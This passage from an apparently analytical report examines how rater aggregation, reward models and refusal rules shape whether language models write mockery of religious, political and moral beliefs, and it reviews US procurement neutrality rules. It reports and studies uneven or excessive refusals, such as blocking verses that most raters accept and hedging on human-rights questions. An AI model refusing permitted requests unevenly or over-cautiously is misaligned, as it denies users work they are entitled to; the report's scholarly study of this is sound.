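An invented example shows how much depends on the adding up. A developer has one verse mocking the belief of group A and a similar verse mocking the belief of group B. Of the raters in group A, 60% report serious offence at the verse about A's belief. Of the raters in group B, 15% report serious offence at the verse about B's. In each group, 5% report it at the verse about the other group's belief. The developer hires 20 raters from A and 80 from B, and everyone rates both verses:

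Verse about A's belief: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%

Verse about B's belief: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15% = 13%

Developers often settle disagreements between raters by majority vote, which here would label both verses acceptable. The training data would then not show that most of group A objected. Small panels don't help much. If a tenth of the raters belong to group A and each verse goes to three raters at random, A's members will form a majority on only about 3% of the panels.

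In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied what models learn from such votes, using about 20,000 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three raters. The raters disagreed on nearly half of the posts, and the models matched the majority label on about 70% of the disputed ones. Training a model on the split, so that a two-to-one vote counted as 67% and 33%, made no significant difference. Predicting each of 106 raters' labels separately made no significant difference either. That last test may understate how well the method can work, because the model averaged its 106 predictions at the end and so favoured the majority again, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge.

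A reward model can also turn a minority's objection into nothing. Developers commonly fit its scores, r, with a formula for the share of raters who prefer answer x to answer y:

Share preferring x = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

Suppose everyone who objects to the verse about A's belief prefers a refusal, and everyone else prefers the verse. The verse then wins 84% of the comparisons and scores about 1.7 points higher than the refusal. Further training pushes the main model towards whatever scores best, so it may write the verse almost every time rather than 84% of the time. Ali and colleagues mention the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which training disregards minority preferences altogether.

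A cautious developer can produce the opposite result by blocking a verse if any one of five raters, drawn at random from the same pool, objects to it. This rule would block the verse about A's belief 58% of the time and the verse about B's 50% of the time, although at least 84% of raters would accept each verse. Kumar and colleagues noticed this problem in their own data. When they took the highest of five ratings, a single outlier often set the score, so they used the middle rating instead.

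A threshold on the pooled rate falls between these extremes. Suppose the model declines any verse that seriously offends more than 13.5% of all raters. The table shows how the result depends on the number of raters the developer recruits from each group.

| Raters | Offended by verse about A's belief | Offended by verse about B's belief | Which belief the rule protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 from A, 80 from B | 16% | 13% | A's only |
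| 10 from A, 90 from B | 10.5% | 14% | B's only |
| 50 from A, 50 from B | 32.5% | 10% | A's only |

Each person's feelings stay the same from row to row. The more sensitive group, A, gets protection if it supplies more than about 15% of the raters; below that, the less sensitive group gets it instead. Recruiting equal numbers from each group, which sounds fair, gives A the widest lead in any row.

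In a pool like the one in the second row, bystanders affect the pooled rate more than the people whose belief is attacked. If 10% of B's raters objected to the verse about A's belief, instead of 5%, the pooled rate would rise by 4.5 points. A's own rate would have to rise by 45 points to have the same effect. Some groups do object on behalf of others. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) reports that transgender women were especially sensitive to hate directed at gay, lesbian and bisexual people. Sympathetic bystanders may also partly explain why models refuse more often to insult Muslims than Christians, even if few of the raters are Muslims. This is a guess, because developers rarely publish who their raters are or how they voted.

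### Asking only the group concerned

A developer can stop recruitment from deciding the outcome by counting only the raters whose belief the verse mocks. Suppose the model declines a verse if at least 30% of them report serious offence. If 60% of group A and 15% of group B do so, the model declines the verse about A but not the one about B, whether A supplies 10 raters or 50. This method also prevents a large group from outvoting a small one.

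But this rule gives a group's sensitivity its full effect, which Jones objected to. It also requires somebody to decide whose belief a verse is about. A limerick about Jesus concerns Christians first, but the joke survey suggests that many Muslims would also expect a say.

Ranking verses within each group removes the advantage of being easily offended. Suppose A's raters judge ten verses about A's belief and B's raters judge ten about B's. If the model declines the two that each group finds worst, both groups get the same number of refusals. But if the share of raters offended runs from 35% to 85% in A and from 2% to 40% in B, the model will decline a verse that offends 40% of B and write several that offend more than half of A. Members of A would find that hard to accept, and someone who thinks distress matters in itself would agree with them.

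The ranking also depends on which verses the developer tests. Even if all ten verses about veganism are gentle, the model will decline two of them. Supporters of a football club could also claim two refusals, unless the developer has another reason to exclude them.

### What a rating measures

All of these rules assume that reports of offence measure how offended raters feel. Raters may instead be reporting what they think they ought to feel, what they disapprove of, or what they expect to upset other people. Rastogi and colleagues asked raters separately how harmful an image was to them and how harmful others would find it. On a scale from 0 to 4, Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77 for harm to themselves. For harm to others, the averages were 1.35 and 1.15, a gap about half as large.

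People also mean different things by "offensive". When Hindus in Ott and Schweizer's survey marked a joke as offensive, they rated it as okay or better more than two thirds of the time. Christians who marked a joke as offensive usually called it not funny at all. A developer who gave the two groups' reports equal weight would probably overestimate how much the Hindus minded.

People who report offence do not always want the material removed. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, 30% of participants would not have removed any of the comments they rated, though some of them had rated at least one comment extremely toxic. Training a model to treat every report of offence as a request for refusal would therefore misrepresent what these participants wanted.

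Carelessness explains only some of the disagreement. Muhumuza and colleagues studied posts in which raters had highlighted the words behind their labels. Among pairs of raters who split between "hateful" and "offensive", 73% had highlighted substantially overlapping words. These raters had apparently noticed the same thing but had different thresholds for calling it hateful. With only three raters per post and no information about their backgrounds, the researchers couldn't tell whether culture or personal temperament explained the difference.

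### The incentive to exaggerate

If people know that reporting offence leads to refusals, they have a reason to report more offence than they feel. Unlike the effect Simpson described, this exaggeration can happen without anyone's feelings changing.

The rules in the example reward exaggeration to different degrees. With 20 raters from A and 80 from B, the pooled rate for the verse about B's belief is 13%, just under the threshold. If one more member of B claims serious offence, the rate rises to 14% and the belief is protected. Under the rule that counts only the group concerned, 12 more of B's 80 raters would have to exaggerate to reach 30%. Under the ranking rule, a group that inflates all its reports equally gains nothing, because the order stays the same. Its members can still exaggerate selectively to choose which two verses the model declines, but they can't make it decline a third.

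None of the rating studies tested for this kind of exaggeration. Most paid raters have little reason to exaggerate. They see a few dozen items, don't know how the developer will use their answers and want to finish the task. But Ali and colleagues told participants that their answers would help to train future models, which gives a committed believer some motive. The risk is probably greater when developers learn from users' complaints, because a campaign group can ask thousands of supporters to make the same complaint.

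Exaggeration is hard to filter out because it looks like sincere sensitivity. Ott and Schweizer discarded 16 surveys in which people had marked more than half of the jokes as offensive. Some of those people may have been clicking at random, but a devout person who hated irreverent jokes would have given the same answers. Rastogi and colleagues looked for the opposite problem, flagging raters for a manual check if they chose "not harmful" more than 35 times in roughly 55 items. A tolerant person might do that honestly. A quality check can therefore shift a group's average before anyone compares the groups.

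### Dissenters and small faiths

A single figure for a group doesn't represent the members who disagree. In the invented example, 40% of group A don't report serious offence at the verse about their belief, but the rule that counts only the group concerned overrides them. With a threshold of 30%, the rule could override as many as 70%. In the joke survey, just over half of Muslims' answers about the jokes on Islam were "not offensive".

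Some dissenters want the material for their own use. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) examines slurs reclaimed by members of the targeted group and finds that automated moderation doesn't capture how much attitudes vary within a community. Religious satire similarly appeals to believers who joke about their own clergy and to people who have left the faith. A developer also has to decide whether an ex-Muslim counts as a member of the group concerned. If she doesn't, the people with the most personal reasons for criticising a religion will have no say in whether a model may help them.

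Surveys and rating panels include few members of small faiths. Ott and Schweizer had only a handful of Jewish, Buddhist and Mormon respondents, so they combined them with other respondents and reported no separate results. Similarly, a panel could rate a limerick about Joseph Smith without including any Mormons.

Asking only a handful of raters also gives erratic results. Suppose 15% of a small faith's members would report serious offence at a verse, and the developer asks five members. The chance that at least two object, which would pass the 30% threshold, is about one in six. The same faith could gain protection against one verse and lose it against a nearly identical one by luck. Kumar and colleagues chose five raters per comment after a pilot in which five raters came close to the average of ten on 78% of comments. That is reasonable for estimating what Americans in general think of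 a comment, but it doesn't estimate what Mormons think of it.

### What the corrections assume

Researchers and statisticians have several ways to correct for these problems.

| Correction | What it fixes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Give raters a definition or examples | Some differences in how people use the scale | The definition doesn't favour one group's idea of offence |
| Compare each answer with that rater's own average | Habitually high or low scores | Groups are equally offended on average |
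| Keep every rating instead of the majority's | The loss of minority judgements from the data | Later training won't average them away |
| Recruit more raters from small groups | Estimates based on a few people | The recruits are typical of their group |
| Give each group a chosen weight, like seats on a jury | Accidents of recruitment | Somebody can justify the weights |
| Set a separate threshold for each user | Differences between individuals | The user is the person who might be offended |

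Defining offensiveness for raters seems to help only a little. When Davani and colleagues gave half of their raters a definition of extremely offensive language, the differences between regions shrank but remained significant. Comparing each rater's scores with that rater's own average is more powerful but riskier. It removes an error if devout people score high because they use the top of the scale more freely, but if they are more upset, it removes what the developer wanted to measure. The developer can't tell which is true from the ratings alone.

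Some experimental evidence supports keeping every rating. *DICES Dataset* (2023) recorded how each demographic group rated chatbot conversations, so that researchers could compare ways of combining the ratings. Ali and colleagues trained models on one set of ratings combined in different ways. Keeping all the ratings reduced the toxicity of the models' answers by 0.242 on their measure, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for using only unanimous cases. Part of that advantage may come from having more data, since raters disagreed about 85% of the answers. Lower toxicity is also a questionable goal for satire, because a model that learned to avoid anything a minority disliked would score well on this measure but be bad at writing satire.

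Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting raters from the communities that hateful posts target, but they worry about harm to those raters, who would spend their days reading abuse of people like themselves. They want fair pay, clear warnings and mental health support, and they caution against treating any recruit as speaking for a whole community. They also describe the jury method, which they couldn't test because their data didn't record who the raters were. For a verse about Muhammad, a developer using this method might give half of the jury seats to practising Muslims, a quarter to former Muslims and a quarter to everyone else. The method makes that choice visible, which is better than letting the mix depend on who signed up, but the ratings can't show that half is the right share.

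Setting a separate threshold for each person avoids having to decide what a whole group finds offensive. Kumar and colleagues adjusted an existing toxicity filter to each person's ratings and improved its accuracy by 86% on average. Adjusting it to demographic groups improved accuracy by only 22%, which fits the evidence that people within a group disagree a great deal. Davani and colleagues warn that moderation policies shouldn't necessarily differ for a group just because it reports more offence.

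A personal threshold suits a reader who wants to avoid certain comments. It helps much less in a dispute about the Muhammad limerick, because the user who asks for the verse wants to read it, and most of the offence is felt by people who will never read it but are offended to know it exists.

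## Does a private company's model have to be neutral, and can it be?

A private company usually picks the raters and sets the thresholds. Rawls and Dworkin argued that governments should be neutral, and governments can fine or imprison people who disagree with them. A company whose model declines to write a limerick about Muhammad does neither, so Rawls's and Dworkin's arguments don't automatically apply to it.

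Fisher and colleagues assume that a private company's model has to be neutral. They quote Rawls on the neutral state, then add that the same abstract principles apply to private actors such as AI developers, a step that needs an argument.

### What a company owes its users

Companies, like individuals, have freedom of expression, which the First Amendment protects in the United States. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that treated platforms' moderation decisions as protected speech. The ruling was about social media, not text a model writes on request, but a law forcing a company to produce the limerick could face a similar challenge. But a legal right to be partial doesn't make partiality fair. A newspaper may print only letters from Catholics, but other readers can reasonably complain if it calls itself a paper for everyone.

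Users can also choose a different model. *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) describes hyder.ai, a chatbot built around Shia Islamic sources and scholarship. Few people would expect it to be neutral between Islam and atheism, and a Sunni Muslim who finds it one-sided can use another chatbot. Fisher and colleagues use the term "neutrality through diversity" for the idea that many slanted systems can together give people a balanced choice, as newspapers sometimes do.

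For this to work, people need a real choice of models and some idea of how each one leans. In 2025, Fisher and colleagues thought neither condition held, because most models leaned liberal and developers rarely published their biases. There may be more choice in satire, since two models in the Oversight Board's tests refused almost nothing. But people who use a model through school or office software usually didn't choose it.

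The best argument for a duty of neutrality is scale. More than a billion people use AI, and a handful of companies supply most of the models they use. Other editors can still print a joke about Muhammad that one editor rejects, but when a developer trains a popular model to decline such jokes, the rule applies in every country, to ex-Muslims and satirists as well as to bullies.

A company can also take on a duty to be neutral through what it promises. OpenAI has published a fairness rule, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. Users who rely on such statements have a complaint if the model doesn't live up to them, whether or not the company would otherwise have had a duty to be neutral. The duty therefore seems strongest for a general-purpose assistant whose maker advertises it as fair, and weakest for a product like hyder.ai.

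### Does declining to write a joke restrict anyone's speech?

When a model refuses to write a limerick, the user can still write it, so the refusal is very different from the seizure of a film. A human ghostwriter who turned down the job would not be censoring anyone, but a word processor that blocked a writer from saving a document mocking Muhammad would seem to interfere with the writer's own speech.

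A model can resemble a ghostwriter or a word processor. It is closer to a ghostwriter when it composes a limerick from a one-line request, and closer to a word processor when an ex-Muslim asks it to correct the grammar in satire she drafted herself. Refusing her does much more harm than refusing someone who wanted a quick laugh.

Even if a refusal restricts nobody's speech, refusing unequally may still be unfair. In 2018, though, the UK Supreme Court ruled that a Belfast bakery had not discriminated by refusing to ice a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage", because the owners objected to the message and would have refused it to any customer. By that reasoning, a company that refuses everyone a limerick about Muhammad does not discriminate against anyone, even if it will write one about Marx.

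But the bakers were a family with religious convictions, and the ruling protected them from having to express a message they deeply disagreed with. A company with hundreds of millions of users of every faith can't easily claim that writing a limerick would violate its conscience, particularly if its model mocks four other beliefs on request.

### What the US government requires

The US government has begun to require neutrality in the language models it buys. Trump (2025), in *Executive Order 14319—Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told federal agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be nonpartisan and not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order also says the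 government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

One of the order's complaints is that a model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races, which amounts to a failed matched request. But the order might not cover a similar difference between religions, because it forbids only ideological judgements that developers encode intentionally. A model that learned caution about Islam from its raters would probably not violate it. The order also allows judgements that users ask for or can readily see, and vendors can comply with this part by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations. A developer could therefore have a rule that protects Muhammad but not Marx if it published the rule.

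In December 2025, the head of the White House budget office issued the guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It requires agencies to write the two principles into new contracts. Agencies may also ask vendors which kinds of output their filters block, whether they have changed the model to comply with foreign regulation, and how the model did in bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

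In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, worked on making this a standard contract clause. The March draft would have barred contractors from refusing outputs because of their own discretionary policies, according to LexBlog, a network of law blogs. Read literally, that could have required a model to write all five limericks for a federal employee. The March draft also named DEI as a forbidden dogma. The June draft dropped that example and referred only to "ideological dogma", according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The June wording is more neutral, because a state that singles out one contested outlook as dogma is taking a side.

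Industry objected to both drafts of the GSA's AI clause. CGP (2026), a contractors' association, argued that firms that build on another company's model generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality". Will (2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to the June draft.

The final version of the US General Services Administration (GSA) AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says that formal rulemaking will follow. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, finds that the clause no longer bans partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still run automated checks for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

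The Pentagon has kept the original principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a 20 October memo calls compliance mandatory and gives purchasing staff template contract language. A developer that sells to both the Pentagon and civilian agencies may therefore have to meet two definitions of neutrality.

Neither the order nor the budget office's guidance explicitly covers religion. The order mentions the Pope only as an example of a historical figure whose race or sex an image model had changed. "Ideological dogma" could include a religious doctrine, or hostility to one, but the only bias test the guidance suggests is about politics. Truth-seeking and neutrality can also conflict on religious questions. If a user asks whether Joseph Smith found golden plates, a truth-seeking answer might be that no independent evidence supports the story, while a neutral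 answer might give only the Mormon and sceptical accounts, without judging between them.

### Are neutral answers secular answers?

Some religious scholars object that a model that treats all faiths alike by leaving them all out is not neutral. Suppose a user asks how to comfort a friend whose son has died, and the model recommends listening, bringing meals and finding a therapist. This advice doesn't insult any religion, but it is the advice an atheist would give.

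The Consortium for Evaluation of Faith and Ethics in AI tested how often this happens. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, put 150 questions about everyday life to 27 models and counted any mention of a religion, religious practice or religious leader. They also asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect religion to come up in answers to such questions. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* gives these results:

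| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned religion |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

The consortium has a stake in the subject. Brigham Young University (BYU), which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, leads it. The other members are Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) calls them faith-based universities that are perhaps "even obligated" to address the issue. Sinai and Synapses, which interviewed the lead researcher, David Wingate, says the idea came from the Latter-day Saint church. These ties don't make the data wrong, and the researchers published their methods in enough detail for others to find the weak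 points.

One weak point is the survey, which asked about conversations "between two ordinary people", not about AI. It gave "moral laws" as an example of a religious idea, so someone who only expected a friend to say that lying is wrong could have answered yes. Ratings averaged about 3 on a five-point scale, where 3 meant "Maybe".

The choice of questions also widened the gap. The researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which people's expectations and models' answers differed most. Of these, 109 came from real chats, filtered for questions whose answers would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. Another 26 came from Latter-day Saint materials. So the percentages don't measure how often models leave religion out of life advice in general.

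The scoring has problems too. A GPT-5.4 answer that the paper gives as an example of no religious content suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor". The paper's results section also lists grief among the topics where models mentioned religion most, but its discussion lists grief among the topics where they mentioned it least. The 16% figure fits the results section.

Still, models mentioned religion in only about 8% of their answers, and better scoring would probably leave that figure far below what people expected. But people may expect an answer to mention religion without wanting it to. One of the 150 questions was "How old is the universe?" People often expected religion in the answer, and Wingate and colleagues count GPT-5.4's reply of 13.8 billion years as an omission. Most users would probably consider that reply correct. Wingate and colleagues say they do not regard their results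 as evidence of anti-religious bias.

Their more modest claim, that "secularism is not necessarily neutrality", is hard to deny. If models recommend therapists to millions of grieving people and never mention clergy, they make therapy look like the standard kind of help. In the interview, Wingate says he would like a model to add that religious perspectives exist and offer to explore them. The interviewer, DZ Kalman, describes the opposing view, that any religious content favours somebody's religion, so it is safer for a model to wait until users mention their own.

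Wingate's suggestion would be easy to follow in an answer about grief, but it is harder to apply to every belief system. If a user asks what to cook for a party, should the model add that vegans think eating meat is wrong? Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that every answer leaves something out, and they use people's expectations to decide which omissions matter. But few people would expect this answer to mention veganism, so the standard favours widely held beliefs, much as a pooled offence rating can favour large groups.

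Mentioning religion more often doesn't make a model fairer between religions. Grok 4.20 mentioned religion more than most models did, but its advice about conversion was the most uneven.

### Fisher and colleagues on approximating neutrality

Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion whom Brown interviewed, says "there is no neutral activity online when it comes to AI". Fisher and colleagues reach the same conclusion about politics, for several reasons:

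1. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject.
2. The middle of the political spectrum is a position too, and saying nothing tends to favour the stronger side.
3. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden.
4. Models learn from biased data and raters, and their randomness means that even a model that is neutral on average can be biased in a particular answer.

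These are good reasons to doubt that a model could be neutral in every sense at once. They are weaker objections to neutrality of treatment, which a tester can check without knowing the developer's intentions or predicting how the verses will affect any creed. The first reason would not trouble most liberals, because they openly defend neutrality as a moral principle. Fisher and colleagues themselves allow that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept the values behind it.

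They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways to approximate it. The applications to the limericks below are this report's own illustrations.

| Technique | Applied to the limericks | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline all five | Frustrates users; refusing only some creates bias |
| Avoidance | Offer facts about each subject instead | Can confuse users, and the choice of facts can imply a view |
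| Reasonable pluralism | Set out what admirers and critics think | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Write the verse and label it one-sided | The verse can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | Treat all five alike, for every user | Ignores what a particular user needs |
| Reflective neutrality | Mock whatever the user already dislikes | Reinforces users' existing views |
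| System transparency | Publish refusal rates for each belief | The bias remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | Leave users to find a model that will write it | Users may not know how models differ |

Uniform neutrality is the closest to neutrality of treatment. Fisher and colleagues define it formally as:

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

M(x | K) is the model's answer to request x given the facts K about the user, and L is a different set of facts. A model that jokes about Islam only for users who say they are Muslim would fail this condition. The formula covers differences between users but not between the subjects of their requests, although the text also gives the example of answering questions about Trump and Obama with similar sentiment. For the limericks, a developer would need a second condition, that the model respond in comparable ways to matched requests about Marx and Muhammad.

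Some of the techniques conflict, so a developer has to choose between them. For example, a model can't both mirror each user's outlook and treat all users alike. Fisher and colleagues suggest matching the technique to the question, so that a model answers directly when asked how to vote but presents several viewpoints when asked about a contested policy.

### Do some beliefs merit less than equal treatment?

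Neutrality can go too far, because few people want a model to give both sides on slavery. Fisher and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has since been replaced, for its opinion on statements based on the UN's declaration of human rights. They thought it should answer directly, but it gave several viewpoints 69% of the time and avoided the question another 17%.

Perfectionists, who think a state may favour better ways of life over worse ones, would say the problem goes beyond slavery. Raz, a perfectionist, thought there were many good ways to live, but that freedom to choose is valuable only when people choose something worthwhile, so a government has no reason to protect worthless options. A perfectionist developer would decide how much protection each belief deserves. It might let its model mock Marxism, because millions died under communist governments, but not veganism, because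 vegans reduce suffering.

A developer can defend favoring some beliefs over others more easily than a state can, because a company doesn't coerce anyone. People value friends who say frankly that a belief is foolish or a group is dangerous, and a model that never does so may be less useful to them.

Liberals can accept some of this. Patten's neutrality already excludes creeds such as Nazism, and a model can be neutral between ways of life without being neutral about facts, such as whether a group cuts off members who leave.

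Liberals and perfectionists still disagree about beliefs that some thoughtful people accept and others reject, such as Mormonism, Marxism and veganism. Liberals reply that a company's staff have no special authority to rank these beliefs for a billion users. Dworkin also objected to more than the use of force to impose such rankings. If a model protects veganism but not Mormonism or Marxism because its developer thinks vegans live better, it treats Mormons and Marxists as people whose convictions matter less, even though nobody punishes them.

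Perfectionists can correctly answer that liberals also rank beliefs when they exclude Nazism, and the line between protected and excluded beliefs can be hard to draw, as Maya Forstater's case showed. But a liberal developer has to judge only creeds that threaten other people's freedom, while a perfectionist developer has to judge every belief a user might ask the model to mock. Equal treatment also doesn't imply equal merit, so a model can write rude limericks about both Marx and veganism without implying that the two are equally sound.

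## Which rule could a model follow?

A developer that wants its model to treat Mormonism, Marxism and veganism alike still has to decide what the model will write about them, since writing every limerick and declining every limerick are equally even-handed. Four rules cover most of the positions people defend:

1. *Protect persons only.* Decline content that demeans or threatens people because of what they believe or the group they belong to. Write anything else about a doctrine, text, practice or revered figure.
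2. *Protect every deeply held belief.* Decline to ridicule any belief that people hold deeply, or anything they revere because of it, whether the belief is religious, moral or political. Reasoned criticism is still fine.
3. *Refuse gratuitous ridicule.* Decline ridicule of any belief when it serves no serious purpose, and write the rest.
4. *Adjust the level.* Keep a short list of things the model always declines, and let the user, the business deploying the model or local norms settle everything else.

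A threshold based on reported offence is not on the list, because its results depend so much on who the raters are.

The table applies the rules to six requests. For the adjustable rule, it compares two businesses, a comedy website and a publisher of children's books for Arab and Muslim readers. The publisher is based on a set of instructions that *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) used to test adjustable models. Those instructions bar anything that readers could see as disrespectful to their religion or heritage.

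| Request | Persons only | Every deep belief | Gratuitous ridicule | Adjustable: comedy site / children's publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay arguing that human beings wrote the Quran | Write | Write, as reasoned criticism | Write | Write / decline |
| Mocking limerick about Muhammad, no purpose given | Write | Decline | Uncertain | Write / decline |
| Mocking limerick about Marx, no purpose given | Write | Decline | Uncertain, but the same answer as for Muhammad | Write / probably write |
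| Statement that Mormons are stupid | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline / decline, if the fixed list covers insults to groups |
| Image of Muhammad for a history lesson | Make | Uncertain: respectful, but many Muslims object to any image | Make | Make / decline |
| Image of Muhammad for a satirical magazine | Make, unless it caricatures Muslims | Decline | Probably make, if satire counts as a serious purpose | Make / decline |

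The rules give the same result for the insult to Mormons and mostly the same result for the essay. They differ on mockery and pictures, which cause most of the real disputes.

### Protecting persons only

The persons-only rule gives the clearest answers. An ex-Muslim can get help with satire without explaining herself, and a tester can use matched requests to check whether other people's satire gets the same treatment. OpenAI drew a similar line in the examples in its October 2025 Model Spec. The model was supposed to refuse to list reasons for putting Christians in camps, but agree to write a paragraph calling conversion therapy for gay and trans people outdated and harmful. The sample answer included a note that this criticised the practice, not any religion.

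The rule mainly burdens devout people who feel mockery of a revered figure as a personal injury, like the man in Cairo whom Mahmood interviewed. It also burdens minorities who face coded hostility. Suppose a user asks for a wistful poem about a street where the call to prayer has drowned out the birdsong and nobody smiles any more. The poem would name no group and insult nobody, but most readers would understand that it blames Muslims.

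Automated systems are bad at spotting implicit hate speech. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested commercial moderation services and found that all of them struggled with it. The services relied too heavily on words that name a group, so they also tended to flag harmless sentences that mentioned Muslims or Jews. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that moderators built on language models were also weak at detecting subtle hate speech. Both papers tested systems that classify text other people have written. A model that writes the poem itself at least has the whole request to work from, and newer models are probably better at detecting hints. But a model can't detect a user's unstated plan to post the poem through a Muslim neighbour's door every morning.

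So the persons-only rule lets some coded hostility through, but a broader rule would not catch much more. The birdsong poem doesn't ridicule a doctrine or a prophet, so a ban on mocking Islam would miss it and would also block the ex-Muslim's satire. Developers would do better to train models to identify whom a text targets, even when the text doesn't name them. Models trained this way will wrongly refuse some requests, because an honest poem about a changing neighbourhood can look much like a hostile one.

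A model can also apply the rule unequally, even if its wording treats every group the same. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) put seven protected groups into the same 421 sentence templates and tested hate speech classifiers on them. The classifiers made persistently more errors for some groups than for others, and their high overall accuracy hid this. A developer that adopted the persons-only rule would need to publish results for each group, including political groups if the rule covers them.

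### Protecting every deeply held belief

Equal protection would treat a committed vegan's beliefs the same way as a devout Muslim's. It would spare the man in Cairo an injury that the persons-only rule does not cover, and nobody would have to decide whether a conviction counts as a religion.

This rule would also silence much political criticism, which would benefit whoever is in power. A model following it could not write a parody of a nationalist party's manifesto for a campaigner, though it could still write an essay against Marxism for an economist, because the rule allows reasoned criticism.

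This rule would also stop a model from helping believers with some of their own forms of expression, such as mockery. In the First Book of Kings, Elijah taunts the prophets of Baal by suggesting that their god may be asleep. The model could not write a similar scene about a religion people practise today. It also could not help a vegan make a poster mocking hunting if hunters see their way of life as a matter of conviction.

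Someone would also have to decide which beliefs are deep. If the developer accepted every claim that a belief is deep, devotion to a football club would qualify. If it asked for evidence, complaints would be the easiest kind to collect, and the rule would gradually become one based on offence.

### Can a model recognise gratuitous ridicule?

The gratuitousness rule is close to the guide to conduct that Jones proposes in his statement for RE:ONLINE. It protects Muhammad and Marx on the same terms and allows satire that has a point. But Jones wanted journalists and satirists to apply the test to their own work, whereas a model would apply it to someone else's, often based on a one-line request.

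The October 2025 Model Spec also used the word "gratuitous". In it, OpenAI told its models to avoid gratuitous abuse of individuals unless someone explicitly asked for it, and gave the example of a model roasting a short, balding computer science professor at his own request. The professor agreed to be the target of the joke, but nobody can agree on Muhammad's behalf. A gratuitousness rule with the same exception would also never stop a mocking limerick, because everyone who requests one has explicitly asked for mockery.

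Without that exception, the model has to judge purpose. The studies available don't test this on religious satire. The nearest evidence comes from *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), which looked at slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. The same word can be an insult in one post and a friendly greeting in another, so a moderator has to work out what the speaker is doing with it. The study reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by luck:

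κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Across three slurs, the AI systems had kappa scores between −0.10 and 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If chance alone would produce agreement on half the posts, a kappa of 0.30 means agreement on 65% of them. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, worse than guessing.

Steering helped one system, Google's ShieldGemma, but only by making it less likely to flag anything. It got no better at telling the two uses apart. A developer that instructs a model to respect satire could likewise find that it lets more verses through, including the pointless ones. The systems also differed so much that a user's treatment would depend on which one a company chose. Some of the audited models, such as GPT-4o and Gemma 2, are now old, and current ones may do better.

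Judgements of this kind also vary with political outlook. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) had models moderate content while playing people with different ideologies. When Llama 3.1 70B judged one set of 688 items, agreement between personas averaged a kappa of 0.56 if they shared an ideology and 0.39 if they didn't. At least one persona dissented on 96% of the items. On a larger set about hateful content, the gap was smaller, 0.77 against 0.70. A model with no assigned persona still has an outlook from its training, which may affect whether it thinks a joke about Marx makes a point.

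Human raters might not provide a firmer standard. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines two widely used sets of human ratings and argues that developers give raters too much unexamined freedom to decide which principle matters most. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, notes that in a substantial share of such ratings the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. He also warns that auditing a model on a fixed collection of texts can miss failures that appear only in the model's own writing. For example, a developer that tested its definition of "gratuitous" on an archive of newspaper cartoons might learn little about the limericks its model writes.

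A model could still check for even-handedness by swapping the target. Before declining a verse that mocks Muhammad, for example, it could check whether it would write the same verse about Joseph Smith. This would catch some unequal refusals, but a model that declined all mockery as pointless would pass.

This rule is hardest on people who can't easily explain what they are doing. A professional cartoonist can state a purpose in one sentence, and a bully can copy that sentence, but a teenager who has just left a strict religious family may know only that she wants to laugh at it.

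### Letting users, businesses or local norms decide

Researchers call attempts to make AI serve people with conflicting values *pluralistic alignment*. In one version, personalised alignment, the model adapts to each user. Both approaches appeal to people who doubt that one rule could suit both a comedy website and a mosque.

In the design by Zhang and colleagues, a business writes its safety rules in ordinary language, and the AI company reviews them before building them into that business's version of the model. Ordinary users can't change them. One of the sample businesses, a game developer, allows discrimination and jokes aimed at a nationality when the story involves a war between nations, but strictly prohibits hateful content based on religion. The developer may have good commercial reasons for this, but adjustable rules still let each business protect some groups more than others.

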